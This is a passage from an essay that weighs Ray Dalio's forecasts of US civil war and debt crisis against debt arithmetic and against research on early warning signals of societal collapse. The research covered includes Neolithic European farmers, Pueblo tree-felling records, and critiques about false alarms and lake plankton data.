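Dalio assigns a country to a stage by combining statistics with his own judgement. He measures its power by education, innovation, competitiveness, military strength, trade, output, its importance as a financial centre and the use of its currency abroad. He also considers its debts, inequality and political conflict. Other people can check the statistics, but he gives no rule that would lead two observers to put the same country in the same stage. The dividing line matters most between stages 5 and 6, because his definition of "civil war" includes states refusing to obey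 the federal government, even without fighting.

He has nevertheless made some forecasts with dates and probabilities. In the 2021 book, he placed the United States in stage 5 and estimated a chance of about 30% that it would fall into some form of civil war within ten years. In 2024 he raised the figure to 35–40%. In 2025, when he published *How Countries Go Broke*, he said that the United States might have a debt crisis, which he compared to a heart attack, in three years, give or take a year or two. In early 2026 he wrote that the country was on the brink of stage 6. That February he announced that the world order had broken down and that international relations were already in stage 6.

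Of these, only the debt crisis has a date close enough to test the model soon, and he would need to define what counts as one. A failed auction of government bonds would clearly count, while a rise in interest rates would not. The civil-war forecast is harder to judge because a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance may still have been right if no civil war comes by 2031. We would need many such forecasts to see whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

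Dalio's Big Cycle gives only a wide range of dates for a crisis. He says the cycle of debt and political order takes about 80 years, give or take 25. He believes the present order began in 1945, so it could end at any time from 2000 to 2050.

Dalio's earlier record gives a reason for caution. In 1982, after Mexico stopped paying its foreign debts, he told Congress and television viewers that a depression was coming. Instead, American shares began one of their longest rises. Dalio has often said that this mistake taught him to doubt his own certainty.

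Historians have long objected to cycles of this kind. Niall Ferguson argued in *Doom* (2021) that disasters do not arrive in a regular order and that we cannot forecast them from a cycle of history. The objection to Glubb's table also applies to Dalio's cases. Dalio studied the leading powers of the past 500 years, but based much of his account on the Dutch, British and American empires. These are only three cases, and they influenced one another, since each traded with, borrowed from and learned from the one before.

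Economists usually judge public debt without reference to a country's stage of life. If *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *r* is the interest rate on it, *g* is the growth rate of the economy and *p* is the deficit before interest payments, then the yearly change in *d* is roughly

(*r* − *g*)*d* + *p*

If a country's debt is 100% of GDP and interest and growth are both 4%, a deficit of 3% of GDP before interest raises the debt ratio by three percentage points a year. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued in 2019 that debt may cost a country little while interest rates stay below the growth rate. Japan's public debt has been above 200% of GDP for more than a decade without a default. Georgescu makes a related objection to Turchin's index, which is that investors regard American debt as a safe haven.

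Dalio still has grounds for his warning. Interest rates have risen since Blanchard wrote, and the formula shows why a large deficit is dangerous when *r* is above *g*. Dalio recommends cutting the American deficit to about 3% of GDP, which may be good advice. But the case for it depends on interest, growth and borrowing, not on the country's age.

### Why a fragile system recovers slowly

Some researchers look for signs that a society is becoming fragile, without trying to predict when a crisis will come. One such sign is critical slowing down, in which a system that is losing resilience takes longer to recover from small shocks, much as a ball rolls back more slowly in a shallow bowl than in a steep one.

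Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, apply this idea to public opinion. In their model, people's average attitude *A* runs from −1, when everyone is content, to +1, when everyone wants change. Each year it depends on how serious people think their problems are, *P*, on how strongly they follow one another's views, *c*, and on a random shock such as a bad harvest:

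*A*(this year) = tanh(*P* + *cA*(last year) + shock)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. Near a stable attitude *A*\*, a small shock shrinks each year to a fraction *c*(1 − *A*\*²) of its former size. With *c* set at 2, this gives:

| Seriousness of problems, *P* | Stable attitude | Share of a small shock left after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 17% | less than 0.1% |
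| 0.3 | −0.91 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 71% | 19% |
| 0.53 | −0.74 | 91% | 63% |

At a *P* of about 0.533, the contented state disappears and nearly everyone comes to want change. Average attitudes shift only modestly before then, so an observer who tracked only the average could easily miss the danger. Recovery slows much more noticeably as *P* approaches this value.

Slow recovery from shocks changes a series of yearly figures in two ways. Each year's figure becomes more like the previous year's, because the effects of old shocks linger. Statisticians call this rising autocorrelation. The figures also vary more widely, because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded.

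### Tests on Neolithic farmers and Pueblo builders

Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for warning signs of collapse among the early farmers of Europe, between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. They estimated population from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people left more remains to date. An earlier study of 7,944 dates from 12 regions had found that populations boomed after farming arrived and then crashed. According to the abstract reprinted in *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regional records.

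A radiocarbon date covers a range of years, so adding many dates together makes neighbouring years look similar even if the population fluctuated sharply. Remains also decay, which distorts comparisons between earlier and later periods. Downey and his colleagues simulated these effects and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the result. The news report describes the signals as remarkably accurate at predicting which communities would collapse, whereas the abstract reports only signals before collapses that the researchers already knew about.

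Scheffer and colleagues had much better dates for the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States. Archaeologists have recovered enough building timber there to count how many trees people felled each year from about AD 500 to 1300. Construction rose and then fell sharply several times, and each major decline came with changes in pottery, buildings and where people lived. The researchers removed the long-term trend, then measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long.

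Autocorrelation rose before four of the five declines studied. A comparison with 1,000 randomised versions of each series put the probability of getting such a result by chance at an estimated 0.0038. Climate alone could not explain the declines, because some earlier periods that were as bad or worse for growing maize had not led to one. Violence also increased towards the end of several periods, which fits the idea that disputes were becoming harder to settle.

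The most famous case was the exception. The remaining farmers left the Four Corners region late in the thirteenth century, during a severe climatic downturn. The indicators had moved erratically in the decades before, and Scheffer and colleagues attribute this departure largely to outside causes.

The researchers acknowledge that tree-felling is only an indirect measure of how people felt about their society. This evidence still comes closer to showing ageing than a list of lifespans, such as the one Scheffer's team later analysed, because it concerns a society's ability to recover, and old people recover more slowly than young ones. But Pueblo communities started building again after the earlier declines, and autocorrelation was low at the start of the next period, so they had regained their resilience.

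### False alarms and missing alarms

Both studies examined collapses that had already happened, which can produce a false warning signal. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that were not becoming more fragile, though some still went extinct by chance. When they selected 266 of these extinct populations, many showed rising autocorrelation and variance before the collapse. A population that is about to die out by chance must first move steadily away from its normal level, which looks like slow recovery.

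Scheffer and colleagues left the collapses out of their calculations, which helps, but they chose each collapse's start date by looking at the graph, so the start of an unlucky run could still have fallen inside the period they analysed. They used randomised series to test whether ordinary fluctuations could produce the trend, but did not test the effect of selecting a period because it ended in collapse.

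The signals can mislead in other ways. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show these signals despite having no tipping point. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that a population in simple ecological models could collapse without the usual indicators giving any warning.

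We may also be unable to tell from a true alarm what kind of change is coming. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pueblo regions using data from more than 2,500 dwellings. In both, settlement sizes became more varied before a great change in the thirteenth century, but the changes differed. Around Mesa Verde, violence broke out and everyone eventually left. At Zuni, people moved from scattered houses into large planned towns within about a generation, with no sign of fighting. Religious and political institutions had become more varied only at Mesa Verde, so Spielmann and colleagues suggest that Zuni's institutions managed the change.

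Suppose that a signal appears before seven in nine collapses, as in the Neolithic study, and also in 20% of periods that do not end in collapse. If 5% of all periods end in collapse, the chance that a signal is followed by one is

(0.05 × 0.78)/(0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

About five in six alarms would be false. The 20% is an invented figure, because studying only collapsed populations cannot show how often the signal appears in populations that survive.

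Lake ecologists have run a fairer test. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested warning indicators on long plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series with an abrupt transition of the relevant kind and 242 without one. Most indicators did no better than chance. Archaeologists could run a similar test by adding regions whose populations did not collapse and cutting off every record at a date chosen without looking at what came next.
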